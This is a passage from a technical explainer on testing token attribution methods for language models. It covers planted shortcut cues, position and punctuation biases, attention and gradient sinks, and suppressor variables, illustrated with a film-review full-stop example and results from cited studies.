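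These numbers are dated and come from one training run per model, on English tasks with two labels, so they are not a reason to prefer the gradient norm for a current language model. They still show that a good result on one model or cue type does not validate a method for another.

### Making the model need the cue

A model may not use a cue even if the cue always agrees with the label. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark of dog and bird images in which the background always matched the animal. Its designers had assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background, because a model could classify the images from the background alone. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these images could also classify them from the animal alone. An attribution method that highlighted the animal would have failed the benchmark, even though it might have described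 the model correctly.

They solve this by keeping each original label with probability *r*, flipping it otherwise, and then planting the cue to match the new label. Without the cue, a model's expected accuracy cannot exceed the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. At *r* = 0.5 that limit is 50 percent, so a model that scores 95 percent on a large test set must be using the cue. The synthetic reviews of Bastings and colleagues have the same property, because the cue determines each label regardless of the original text.

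Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers in this way on pairs of similar bird species, with planted artifacts such as watermarks and blurring. In the accurate models, nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best, placing 69 percent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 percent of the image, on average.

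Their text experiment is closer to the suspected full-stop shortcut because it uses small, common words. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with an attention layer classified more than 97 percent of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6 percent of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9 percent share of the words, so the attention weights would not have revealed that the model relied on them.

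In a second version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. The first model trained put its attention almost entirely on those articles, so that run alone would have made attention look like an excellent explanation. But over that run and ten more, the useful articles received 15.9 percent of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, even though every run was more than 97 percent accurate.

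Zhou and colleagues recommend a *dry run*. Before explaining their model, developers train other models that must use known features and check that their chosen method highlights those features. For the film review, they could assign random labels to a set of reviews, end the negative ones with a full stop and the positive ones with a semicolon, and fine-tune a copy of the model on them. If the method gives the final punctuation mark a low score in the copy, a low score in the original model is no evidence against a full-stop shortcut. A high score in the copy does not guarantee that the method would detect the shortcut in the original, because fine-tuning on a crude rule may make the copy easier to explain.

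Real shortcuts are usually weaker than planted ones. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), which planted actors' names as cues for GPT-2, criticises earlier studies for covering only extreme cases. A weaker cue, such as a full stop, might push a model slightly towards "negative" while the words still decide most reviews. Testing for this requires cues of varying strength. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted image shortcuts at four rates, expecting attribution to the real contents of the image to fall as the model came to depend on the shortcut. With the paper's own method, the correlation between that attribution and the model's accuracy on clean images was 0.85 for one dataset and 0.82 for the other. When Zhou and colleagues varied *r*, SHAP followed the expected trend for watermarks, but none of their methods clearly did for the other artifacts.

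### Cues the analyst does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when, unlike in a dry run, the analyst doesn't know where to look. They trained image models to associate one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They classed a model as reliant if more than 85 percent of those images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent switched for every cue.

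They then compared heat maps by visual similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical. In X-rays of hands with the tag in view, maps from the model that relied on the tag resembled the correct map, which highlights only the tag, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81 across four attribution methods. So the methods could confirm a visible cue that the analyst already suspected. But maps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also resembled that map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, so an analyst could easily have concluded that a normal model relied on the tag. No method reliably detected the background blur, even when the analyst knew about it.

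Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may only inspect X-rays without one. For three of the four methods, the maps of those X-rays differed considerably between the model that relied on the tag and the normal model, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods can't reliably expose an unknown cue. The difference would be hard to use, because an analyst usually has no normal model for comparison and the map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports the same problem with a planted patch. A heat map of a misclassified image couldn't reveal the patch because the patch wasn't in that image, so finding the cause required searching the training data.

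Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3, the midpoint, with gradient heat maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about such cues. The median fell to 2 only among people who had received the warning and used a different kind of explanation, which scores concepts that the user names in advance.

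Most of this evidence comes from images and may not fully apply to text. A method can highlight a suspicious word, whereas a blurred background has no clear location. But text also has diffuse cues, such as length or grammatical form. Bastings and colleagues planted only word-like cues, partly because they doubted that anyone could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

Missing cues are a problem because an attribution method can't highlight a token that isn't there. For example, a model with a full-stop shortcut may answer "positive" because there is no full stop. Zhou and colleagues found that attribution methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar gap inside a language model. Using pairs of texts with a known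 difference in sentiment, they scored features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into simpler parts. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a relevant feature above an irrelevant one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.792 when they had inserted the sentiment and 0.520 when they had deleted it.

An analyst who does not suspect a particular cue can test a list of candidates. *UNMASK* (2026) does this with texts in which a candidate cue is present but points to the wrong label, and checks whether the model gives that label more often than when the cue is absent. This works only if a person or program has put the right cue on the list. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders.

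### A known reason inside the prompt

Large language models can learn a rule from examples in the prompt, so experimenters can plant a cue there as well. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models examples that fit two rules, plus one example that fits only one of them. If "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", the rule could be to add two letters or to double them. Another example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two, so the model should turn "i" into "iii". A good attribution method should give the "vvv" example a high score.

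They built five tasks of this kind, along with a simple memory task, and tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, all small and dated by late-2026 standards. To make sure the models could do the tasks, they fine-tuned them first and analysed only correct answers. They scored each example by summing its tokens' scores, except in leave-one-out, where they removed the whole example. With ten examples in the prompt, guessing would rank the example that settles the answer first 10 percent of the time.

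Leave-one-out generally worked best, which Ye and colleagues attribute partly to a design that favours it. Among the gradient methods, the size of the gradient alone tended to beat both gradient times input and integrated gradients, and integrated gradients did worst. This agrees with the BERT result. The gradient methods tended to get worse as models got larger, whereas asking the model which example had been most informative worked better in larger models. But asking the model worked less well as the prompt grew to 50 and 100 examples, where gradient methods held up. No method was reliable across all the tasks and models.

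Ye and colleagues investigated why even leave-one-out often missed the settling example. In another task, the rule was either to pick the letter in a fixed position or to pick the odd letter out. When they removed the settling example, Gemma-2-2B still answered correctly 98.0 percent of the time if the rule was about position, but only 0.5 percent if it was about the odd letter. The model assumed the position rule unless something in the prompt contradicted it. Leave-one-out ranked the settling example first in 56.0 percent of cases in this task, compared with 92.2 percent in the adding-or-doubling task, where the model's preference for one rule was much weaker.

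Ye and colleagues treat this as a limitation of leave-one-out, but the problem may be the test. If the model would have assumed the position rule anyway, the example that settled which rule applied made little difference to its answer, and a low score is correct. The two rules were equally common, so the model's average accuracy without the example was about 49 percent. This would have passed a check for chance-level accuracy even if the model didn't need the example in about half of the cases. Experimenters should check accuracy separately for each rule or label.

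A planted-rule test from November 2026 uses a newer type of language model, which returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing any text. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested attribution on such models with two kinds of planted rule. Under an OR rule either of two cues is enough, and under an AND rule both have to be present. With outputs of 0 and 1, each cue has a Shapley value of 0.5 under both rules, so separate scores for the tokens can't tell the rules apart. An *interaction score* for the pair can:

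I = *f*(both) − *f*(first only) − *f*(second only) + *f*(neither)

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND. With more tokens, the Shapley version averages this quantity over sets of the remaining tokens.

Real models don't output exact zeros and ones, and probabilities near 1 change little when the evidence changes. In Delaunay's illustration, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), from 4.5 to 2.8, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Explaining the log-odds made OR rules easier to recover when probabilities were extreme, but it made AND rules harder to recover and didn't consistently help on natural text. Testing only OR cues would therefore have made log-odds look like the better choice.

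### Finding the token and knowing its role

A method that finds planted cues can still raise false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models have a full-stop shortcut, and a method highlights the full stop in 99 of those and in 270 of the other 900. A test on only the models with the shortcut would show a 99 percent detection rate, but only about 27 percent of all the models where the method highlights the full stop would have the shortcut. The test should therefore include models that are given the token but have no reason to use it, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their normal models.

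Even correct highlights don't show the rule the model follows. With an ordered pair, a perfect method highlights #0 and #1 in every text, whichever label the model gives. The highlights don't show that the order matters, which Bastings and colleagues knew because they had planted the rule.

The special tokens also had no prior meaning for a reader to misinterpret, whereas a reader may read an explanation into a full stop or the word "drags". A dry run with a planted full stop can show that a method finds the mark when it decides the label. But the method could also correctly give the full stop a high score in a model that stores a review's sentiment there, and the dry run would not show which of these two uses explained a high score.

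## Credit that comes from the method: function words, punctuation and position

The full stop in the film review is a punctuation mark, one of the most common tokens in English, and the last token of the review. An attribution method can give a token more credit for any of these reasons, regardless of how the model uses it. This is called *lexical bias* when the method favours particular words or punctuation marks, and *position bias* when it favours particular places in the text. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary reviews because the last token is nearly always a punctuation mark.

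### Texts with random labels

Kamp and colleagues could separate the two biases by using random 20-token strings of full stops and commas, in which either mark can appear anywhere. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, on 8,000 strings, using ten random seeds for each model. The classifiers performed at about chance level on new strings. The researchers then used six attribution methods to score the tokens of 1,000 test strings, and counted which token each method ranked first. Without bias, each position should come first in 5 percent of strings and each mark in about half.

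They measure bias as the Jensen–Shannon distance between the observed shares *P* and these even shares *U*:

JS(*P*, *U*) = √( ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *U* log₂(*U*/*M*) )

*M* is the average of *P* and *U*, and the sums run over the 20 positions or the two marks. The distance is 0 when the observed shares are equal.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Mark, BERT | Mark, ModernBERT |
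|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient alone | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The position and mark columns have different scales. A method that always picked the same position would score about 0.92, while one that always picked the full stop would score about 0.56. On ModernBERT, the gradient alone strongly favoured the first token of the string. Integrated gradients spread its top scores more evenly over the positions but gave them to full stops more often than to commas. Its distance of 0.10 means that it gave a full stop the top score in a little over 60 percent of strings.

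A method's bias can also change with the data. In another random-label task, where each text was a shuffled set of different punctuation marks, the gradient alone showed almost no position bias on ModernBERT (0.05) but a very large lexical bias (0.56). Across all three artificial tasks, ModernBERT had the lower position bias in 13 of 18 comparisons, and BERT had the lower lexical bias in 15. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off, although two models are too few to establish one.

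The classifiers can't be the only source of this pattern, because the methods gave different results for the same trained classifiers, but they may contribute to it. A classifier trained on noise may lean slightly towards one label when the first token is a comma, and a method that highlights the first token would then be faithful to the classifier. Kamp and colleagues also ran two standard removal tests, which gave values near zero for every method and so could not identify the most biased one. These values don't show that the classifiers ignored the highlighted tokens, because the tests track the probability of the correct label, and rises and falls in that probability can cancel out when the labels are random.

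For a more natural task, Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise statements about cause and effect. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six possible orders. If one sentence carries the strongest signal, it takes each position in two of the six orders, so the token with the highest attribution should fall in each position a third of the time. BERT's attributions were skewed towards the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts, while ModernBERT's were mostly closer to even. BERT's skew could come from the model rather than the attribution method, since BERT may rely more on whichever sentence comes last.

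In the non-causal texts, the methods also picked more function words and punctuation. A method has to rank some token first even when nothing in the text stands out, and its preferences probably matter most then. A strong cue can outweigh those preferences, which may explain why the size of the gradient did so well at finding planted cues in BERT, although the gradient alone was the most position-biased method here.

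### A password in irrelevant text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested attribution on much longer prompts. Their test adapts the *needle in a haystack*, a common check of whether a model can find one fact in a long text. The prompt has a system instruction, a long irrelevant passage (the filler), a secret message somewhere inside that passage, and a question at the end. One message gives "Yin" as the password to the zone of Hagazin, and the question asks for the password. After confirming that the model answers correctly, Zhang and colleagues attribute the token "Yin" to the tokens of the prompt and calculate the *hit ratio*:

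hit ratio = (credit on the instruction, message and question) / (credit on the whole prompt)

The table gives results for LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, as percentages. An even split gives every token the same score. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from sampled sets of tokens, TDD tracks how internal states change the predicted next token, and AtMan alters the attention to a token and measures the effect. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, which combines the attention of many heads using a learned weight for each.

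| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 7.50 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 1.88 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 8.21 | 4.44 | 2.28 |
| Gradient times input | 12.20 | 4.44 | 3.49 | 1.68 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 14.82 | 9.91 | 5.24 |
| TDD | 15.57 | 10.83 | 7.29 | 3.37 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 16.69 | 12.67 | 4.34 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 18.27 | 12.28 | 6.62 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the existing methods assigned over half of the credit to filler even in the shortest prompts. At 1,000 tokens, the best method assigned 79 percent to filler. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods came close to the even split, and gradient times input fell below it at 4,000 tokens. Results on two newer models were similar.

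The fall in hit ratio with length exaggerates the decline in attribution quality, because longer prompts contain more filler tokens that receive credit. The relevant parts make up about 75 tokens. A method that always gave each of them four times the score of a filler token would have a hit ratio of 24 percent at 1,000 tokens and 7 percent at 4,000, even though it distinguished relevant tokens from filler equally well at both lengths. AT2's hit ratios are close to these. For someone reading only the top few highlights, precision at *k* would be more informative than the hit ratio.

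In a heat map of AT2's scores, the misplaced credit is concentrated on function words such as "the", "is" and "of", and on sentence and paragraph breaks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods credit tokens that are prominent in the model's attention as if they affected the output. The map is good evidence about AT2, which is built from attention. It is weaker evidence about TokenSHAP, which removes tokens and measures the change, and whose errors may come mostly from sampling too few of the possible sets of tokens.

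### Turning up the attention

Zhang and colleagues also propose a method of their own, *attention-bias optimisation*. Each attention head gives every position it can draw on a raw score, and a function called *softmax* converts the raw scores into weights that add up to 1. If *z*ⱼ is the raw score of position *j*, its weight is

*a*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ)

The method adds a number αⱼ to token *j*'s raw score in every head and layer, then adjusts these numbers to minimise

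−log *p*(output, given the prompt and α) + λ Σ σ(αⱼ)

The first term rewards changes that make the output more likely. In the second term, σ maps each α to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets how strongly the method penalises large values, which keeps most scores low. The final α is the token's score.

The idea came from prompts that gave three contradictory passwords, where the model tended to choose the first. Raising the attention to the second message increased the probability of its password from about 14 to 40 percent and changed the model's answer.

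On LLaMA-2-7B, attention-bias optimisation had a hit ratio of 41.75 percent at 1,000 tokens, about twice AT2's, and 18.83 percent at 4,000, so more than half of the credit still fell on filler at both lengths. Zhang and colleagues also deleted the 95 percent of tokens with the lowest scores from question-answering prompts. Qwen3-14B then answered 51.2 percent of the questions correctly when the scores came from attention-bias optimisation, and 36.2 percent when they came from AT2. This test is stronger evidence of an improvement than the hit ratio because it doesn't require deciding in advance which tokens matter.

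But a high α shows that attending more to a token would make the output more likely, not that the model relied on the token. Zhang and colleagues took 50 maths problems that a model had answered wrongly after misreading a word, and manually increased its attention to that word. The model then solved 45 of them. The increase had a large effect because the model had previously attended too little to those words.

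### Does the filler do nothing?

The hit ratio counts all credit on filler as an error, on the assumption that filler has no causal influence on the answer. The filler contains no information about the password, but a full stop just before the secret message may help the model separate the message from the surrounding text, and the model may use other punctuation to store information. The filler as a whole also matters, because models find facts less reliably in the middle of a long text than near the beginning or end. Deleting the filler could therefore make "Yin" more likely.

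The assumption is especially worth testing with AT2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a token's influence as the effect of removing it, and they trained AT2 to predict these effects. If AT2 still assigns credit to filler tokens, either its predictions are poor on these prompts or some of those tokens do affect the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' way of removing tokens could settle this. They block all attention to the chosen tokens, in every head and layer, which leaves the rest of the prompt in place. An experimenter could block the 20 highest-scoring filler tokens and calculate

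drop = log *p*("Yin", full prompt) − log *p*("Yin", tokens blocked)

and then do the same for many random sets of 20 filler tokens, matched for type, so that full stops replace full stops. If the highlighted set causes no larger drop than the random sets, the method had no good reason to rank those tokens above the others. If it causes a clearly larger drop, the tokens do some work, and the benchmark was wrong to count their credit as an error. One full stop may be able to stand in for another, so the experimenter should also block all the full stops in the filler together.

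A large drop would still not show whether the choice of tokens matters. The experimenter could test this by swapping the full stops for semicolons.

### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called *attention sinks*, get a lot of attention for reasons unrelated to their meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of them. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets more attention than any other token in 98 percent of heads. Full stops and line breaks can also become sinks. In BERT, many heads in the later layers attend mainly to full stops and commas.

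A common explanation is that a head's softmax weights have to add up to 1, so when no position is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and it goes where it does little harm. Each position contributes its attention weight multiplied by its *value vector*, a list of numbers computed from the state there, and sinks tend to have small value vectors. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, while "drags" has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2. The sink's contribution then has length 0.08, and that of "drags" has length 0.4. Judged by attention weight, the sink seems four times as important as "drags", but it contributes only a fifth as much.

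Sinks may still matter to the model, however. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work on models that process both images and text, where the sink is argued to carry global information and shape the output. Su and colleagues also report that when software discards old tokens to save memory, losing the initial ones can make a model's performance collapse. Blocking attention to a sink may therefore severely harm performance even if the sink's wording is irrelevant.

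In GPT-2, the attention sink depends on position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured the attention from later tokens to the first token. Setting the first token's word embedding to zero left 99.7 percent of that attention in place, but replacing its positional information with that of the second position left only 3 percent. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes a translation model whose sinks depend instead on token type, with language tags and punctuation attracting attention wherever they appear.

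Scores that average attention over heads have all of these problems. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, about the length of a field goal. Averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token in the match report, while AT2 highlighted tokens related to the answer.

*Attention rollout*, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace information back to the input, adds a bias toward early tokens in models that read left to right. Suppose a text has three tokens and every position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, so content plays no part. After one layer, the last position draws a third of its information from each token. After two layers, the shares from the first, second and third tokens are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, and after three they are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in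 Transformers* (2025) proves that attention compounded this way in such models converges on the first token whatever the text means.

Real models don't collapse like this, because each layer adds to the existing state at a position instead of replacing it. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each layer keeps and how much it mixes in, and used these estimates to correct rollout. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between rollout's position profile and the measured influence of the tokens fell from 0.62 to 0.09. Most of the preference for the first token therefore came from rollout. The corrected profiles still often favoured early and late tokens over those in the middle, and this preference comes from the models.

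### Gradient sinks

Gradient-based scores don't read off attention weights, but the same weights affect them. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) measured gradients inside several models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. They call this a *gradient sink*. For one attention head, the gradient that reaches the value vector *v*ₛ at position *s* is

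∇*v*ₛ = Σ *a*ₜₛ *g*ₜ

The sum runs over all positions *t* from *s* onward, *a*ₜₛ is the attention weight from position *t* to *s*, and *g*ₜ is the gradient at the head's output at *t*. Attention thus carries information forward and gradients back through the same connections. If 100 later positions each give the first token a weight of 0.5 and another early token a weight of 0.01, and the gradient at each is *g*, the first token receives 50*g* and the other receives *g*.

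An attribution score may not show the same ratio. Chen, Lin and Yao took the gradient of the training loss, which adds up the prediction errors at every position, whereas an attribution usually explains one logit at the final position. In the last layer, gradients then flow back to earlier tokens only through the final position's attention, so far fewer contributions add up at the first token. They also measured the gradient inside each layer, just after a step that rescales the states, rather than at the embeddings. That step weakens gradients on their way back to the embeddings, most of all where the state is very large, as it typically is at the first token. The study gives good reason to suspect that sinks get high gradient scores, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect in an attribution.

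How much gradient sinks affect a score depends on its formula. The gradient norm increases with whatever part of the concentrated gradient reaches the embedding, while gradient times input can still be small or negative. For integrated gradients, the effect depends on the baseline. If the text and the baseline begin with the same start marker, the difference between the two embeddings is zero, so the marker's score is also zero. Leave-one-out can miss the sink entirely, because deleting the first token moves the next one into its place, where it would become the new sink in a model like GPT-2.

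Gradients can show a position bias even before a model is trained. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found that in Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks with random weights, the final state responds most to the first and last tokens and least to those in the middle. These gradients correctly describe the untrained network but have nothing to do with the meaning of the text. A trained Qwen2 kept the same overall pattern. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, the trained network's gradients also had sharp peaks at the joins. The untrained network's gradients had none, so the peaks reflect something the model learned about the structure of text.

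### Checks on a highlighted token

The easiest check is to change the text around the highlighted token. A user could add a neutral sentence to the end of the film review, such as "I saw it on Tuesday." If the high score moves to the new final full stop, the score depends more on position than on the punctuation mark itself. The method could have a position bias, but a model that stores its prediction at the last punctuation mark would produce the same result. The user would still need to intervene on the model to tell the two apart. For a long prompt, the user can replace the filler with another passage of the same length, with punctuation in the same places. If the credit stays at those places, it doesn't depend on what the passage is about.

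A randomly labelled task gives a baseline for the method. The user shuffles the labels of the reviews, fine-tunes several copies of the model on them, and checks that the copies perform at chance on new reviews. Suppose, as an invented example, that the method ranks the final full stop first in 35 percent of reviews with the original model and in 33 percent with the copies. The highlight then carries almost no information about sentiment. If the figures were 80 and 33 percent, the user would need to examine the original model more closely. A copy with random weights needs no training and reveals the position bias that Chowdhury describes, but it won't reveal attention sinks, which, according to Su and colleagues, appear only after enough training.

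Comparing methods also helps, provided they work in different ways. In the artificial tasks of Kamp and colleagues, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was also the most position-biased in all six combinations of task and model. But four of their six methods use gradients, so a bias shared by gradient methods could look like agreement between different methods. Comparing one gradient method, one removal method and one attention method is better, and a token that only one of them highlights is suspect.

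For attention-based scores, the study of the translation model recommends keeping only content words. This cleans up the display, but it would also hide a model's reliance on full stops as a shortcut.

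## Tokens that matter for a reason other than their wording

A highlighted token that passes these checks probably affects the model's answer. Often the model treats the token's wording as evidence, so that "drags" counts against a film because dragging is bad. But a token can also affect the answer by cancelling noise in other words, by holding information that the model gathered from them, by ruling out a rival answer, or by acting as a signal between two parts of the model. In those cases, an explanation based on the wording leads to wrong predictions about new text.

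### Cancelling noise

Suppose, in an invented example, that a model rates film reviews from two magazines. One magazine gushes about everything and the other is dry about everything, but each publishes as many favourable reviews as unfavourable ones. Let *z* be the verdict, +1 for favourable and −1 for unfavourable. Let *n* be the house style, +3 for the gushing magazine and −3 for the dry one. The warmth of a review's wording depends on both, while the magazine's name at the top of the page depends only on the house style:

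*x*₁ = *z* + *n* (warmth)

*x*₂ = *n* (name)

Warmth alone is a poor guide, because an unfavourable review in the gushing magazine (*x*₁ = 2) is warmer than a favourable one in the dry magazine (*x*₁ = −2). The name alone is useless, because it has no statistical relation to the verdict. But a model that subtracts one from the other gets every review right:

*x*₁ − *x*₂ = (*z* + *n*) − *n* = *z*

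The name is what statisticians call a *suppressor*, an input that is unrelated to the answer but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. The table shows what each input contributes to the output.

| Review | Warmth contributes | Name contributes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, gushing magazine | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Unfavourable, gushing magazine | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Favourable, dry magazine | −2 | +3 | +1 |
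| Unfavourable, dry magazine | −4 | +3 | −1 |

The model only adds and subtracts, so leave-one-out with a zero replacement, gradient times input, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all produce these numbers as scores. The gushing magazine's name gets −3 whether the review is favourable or not, so its score carries no information about the verdict. In the unfavourable review, however, −3 is the largest score in magnitude and has the same sign as the answer. Someone who saw only that review would probably conclude that the model gives films lower ratings when this magazine reviews them. They would expect a low rating for the magazine's next review and would be wrong half the time.

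Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular methods do in a more general version of this problem. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) In their version, the noise in the two inputs is correlated but need not be identical. If the correlation is *c* and the noise has standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the weights of the best possible model have the ratio

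*w*₂ / *w*₁ = −*c* *s*₁ / *s*₂

The model therefore needs the suppressor whenever *c* is not zero, and the suppressor's weight can be larger than the informative input's. With *c* = 0.8, *s*₁ = 3 and *s*₂ = 1, it is 2.4 times as large. Keeping only the highest scores would not filter out such a suppressor.

Wilming and colleagues proved that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP assign importance to the suppressor in this setting, and that SHAP does so under both conditional and independent removal. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would reverse the answer, also change the suppressor. A standard test of faithfulness removes a feature and measures how much worse the predictions become. Removing the magazine's name would make them worse, so a method that gave the name a high score would pass the test. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026)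 conclude in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that these tests have the same flaw as the methods they are supposed to check.

A few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero. One, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the magazine example the output equals *z*, which does not vary with the house style, so the name scores 0 and the warmth scores 1. Two others, FIRM and M-plots, start from the model's average output over all inputs that share a value. The average is 0 for both the gushing magazine and the dry one, so the name again makes no difference. All three methods need the data as well as the model.

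Defenders of the ordinary methods can reply that the model does use *x*₂, so a score of −3 is faithful and only the reader's inference is wrong. Chen and colleagues call this being true to the model. They show that, for a linear model, the Shapley value under independent removal is the input's weight times its distance from the average, which here is −1 × (3 − 0) = −3. That score correctly predicts that the output will rise by 3 if someone replaces the magazine's name with a neutral one and leaves the wording alone. Someone who relied on Pattern's score of zero would expect no change.

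Haufe and colleagues reply that people use attributions to compare a model with expert knowledge, look for bias and find causes, and that all three uses depend on the assumption that a highlighted feature is associated with the answer. They also doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning when the output is statistically independent of the feature, as it is here.

The reply seems right about the score. Both sides agree on what the model computes but disagree about which new inputs the score should help predict. If someone edits the name by hand, −3 is the right number. If the new input is another review from the same magazine, the wording changes along with the name, and 0 is a better guide.

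The difference matters most when the suppressor is something people care about. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in both sexes but has a physiological marker whose normal level differs between them. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees a high score on sex might conclude that it affects the risk of disease. In hiring, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a high score on a protected attribute could mean either that the model discriminates or that it removes the attribute's influence from the other inputs. In the second case, deleting the attribute could cause the bias that the developer wanted to avoid. Without the magazine's name, the film model would output *z* + *n* and give every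 film in the gushing magazine a higher rating.

The proofs cover a linear model with two inputs. The 2023 benchmark extended the test to linear classifiers of small synthetic images, where most methods again failed to separate suppressors from informative pixels. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the problem in non-linear models. A language model would likely benefit from learning to correct for house style, dialect or a writer's habits, but these results don't establish how often it does so or how large the resulting scores are.

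### Storing a summary

A punctuation mark that stores a summary contributes almost no information of its own, unlike a suppressor, which supplies the house style. Tigges and colleagues measured how much Pythia-2.8b depends on such storage, using short stories about two people with opposite tastes. One person hates parties and avoids them, the other loves them, and then an invitation to a grand gala arrives. The story ends with "John feels very", and the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous" shows whether the model has kept track of John's taste.

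Researchers patched in value vectors from a story in which the tastes were reversed, and froze the attention weights so that the model could not avoid the patched positions by attending elsewhere. Patching each whole phrase, such as "John hates parties" with its comma, cut the logit difference by 75 percent. Patching only the words before the commas cut it by 38 percent, and patching only the commas cut it by 37 percent. Although the commas were identical in the two stories, the information the model had stored at them mattered about as much as the words "hates" and "loves".

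Reliance on the stored summary grew with distance. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences, such as one about a red hat, between the statement of each person's taste and the rest of the story. They then divided the effect of patching the full stop after the statement by the effect of patching the words before it. The ratio was 0.29 with no extra text, 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22, so at 22 tokens patching the full stop had the larger effect. A gap of 22 tokens is tiny compared with current prompts, so extrapolating would be rash, but the trend suggests that highlighted punctuation may be more common in long documents.

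The effect also appeared in real film reviews. The researchers identified a direction in the model's states, meaning a particular combination of the numbers, that separates positive from negative text. They then erased this direction in reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Erasing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent and the logit difference by 71 percent. Erasing it only at commas lowered each by 18 percent. Commas account for nearly half of the lost accuracy but only a quarter of the lost logit difference. The paper emphasizes the accuracy figure, which makes the storage at commas look more important than the logit figure does.

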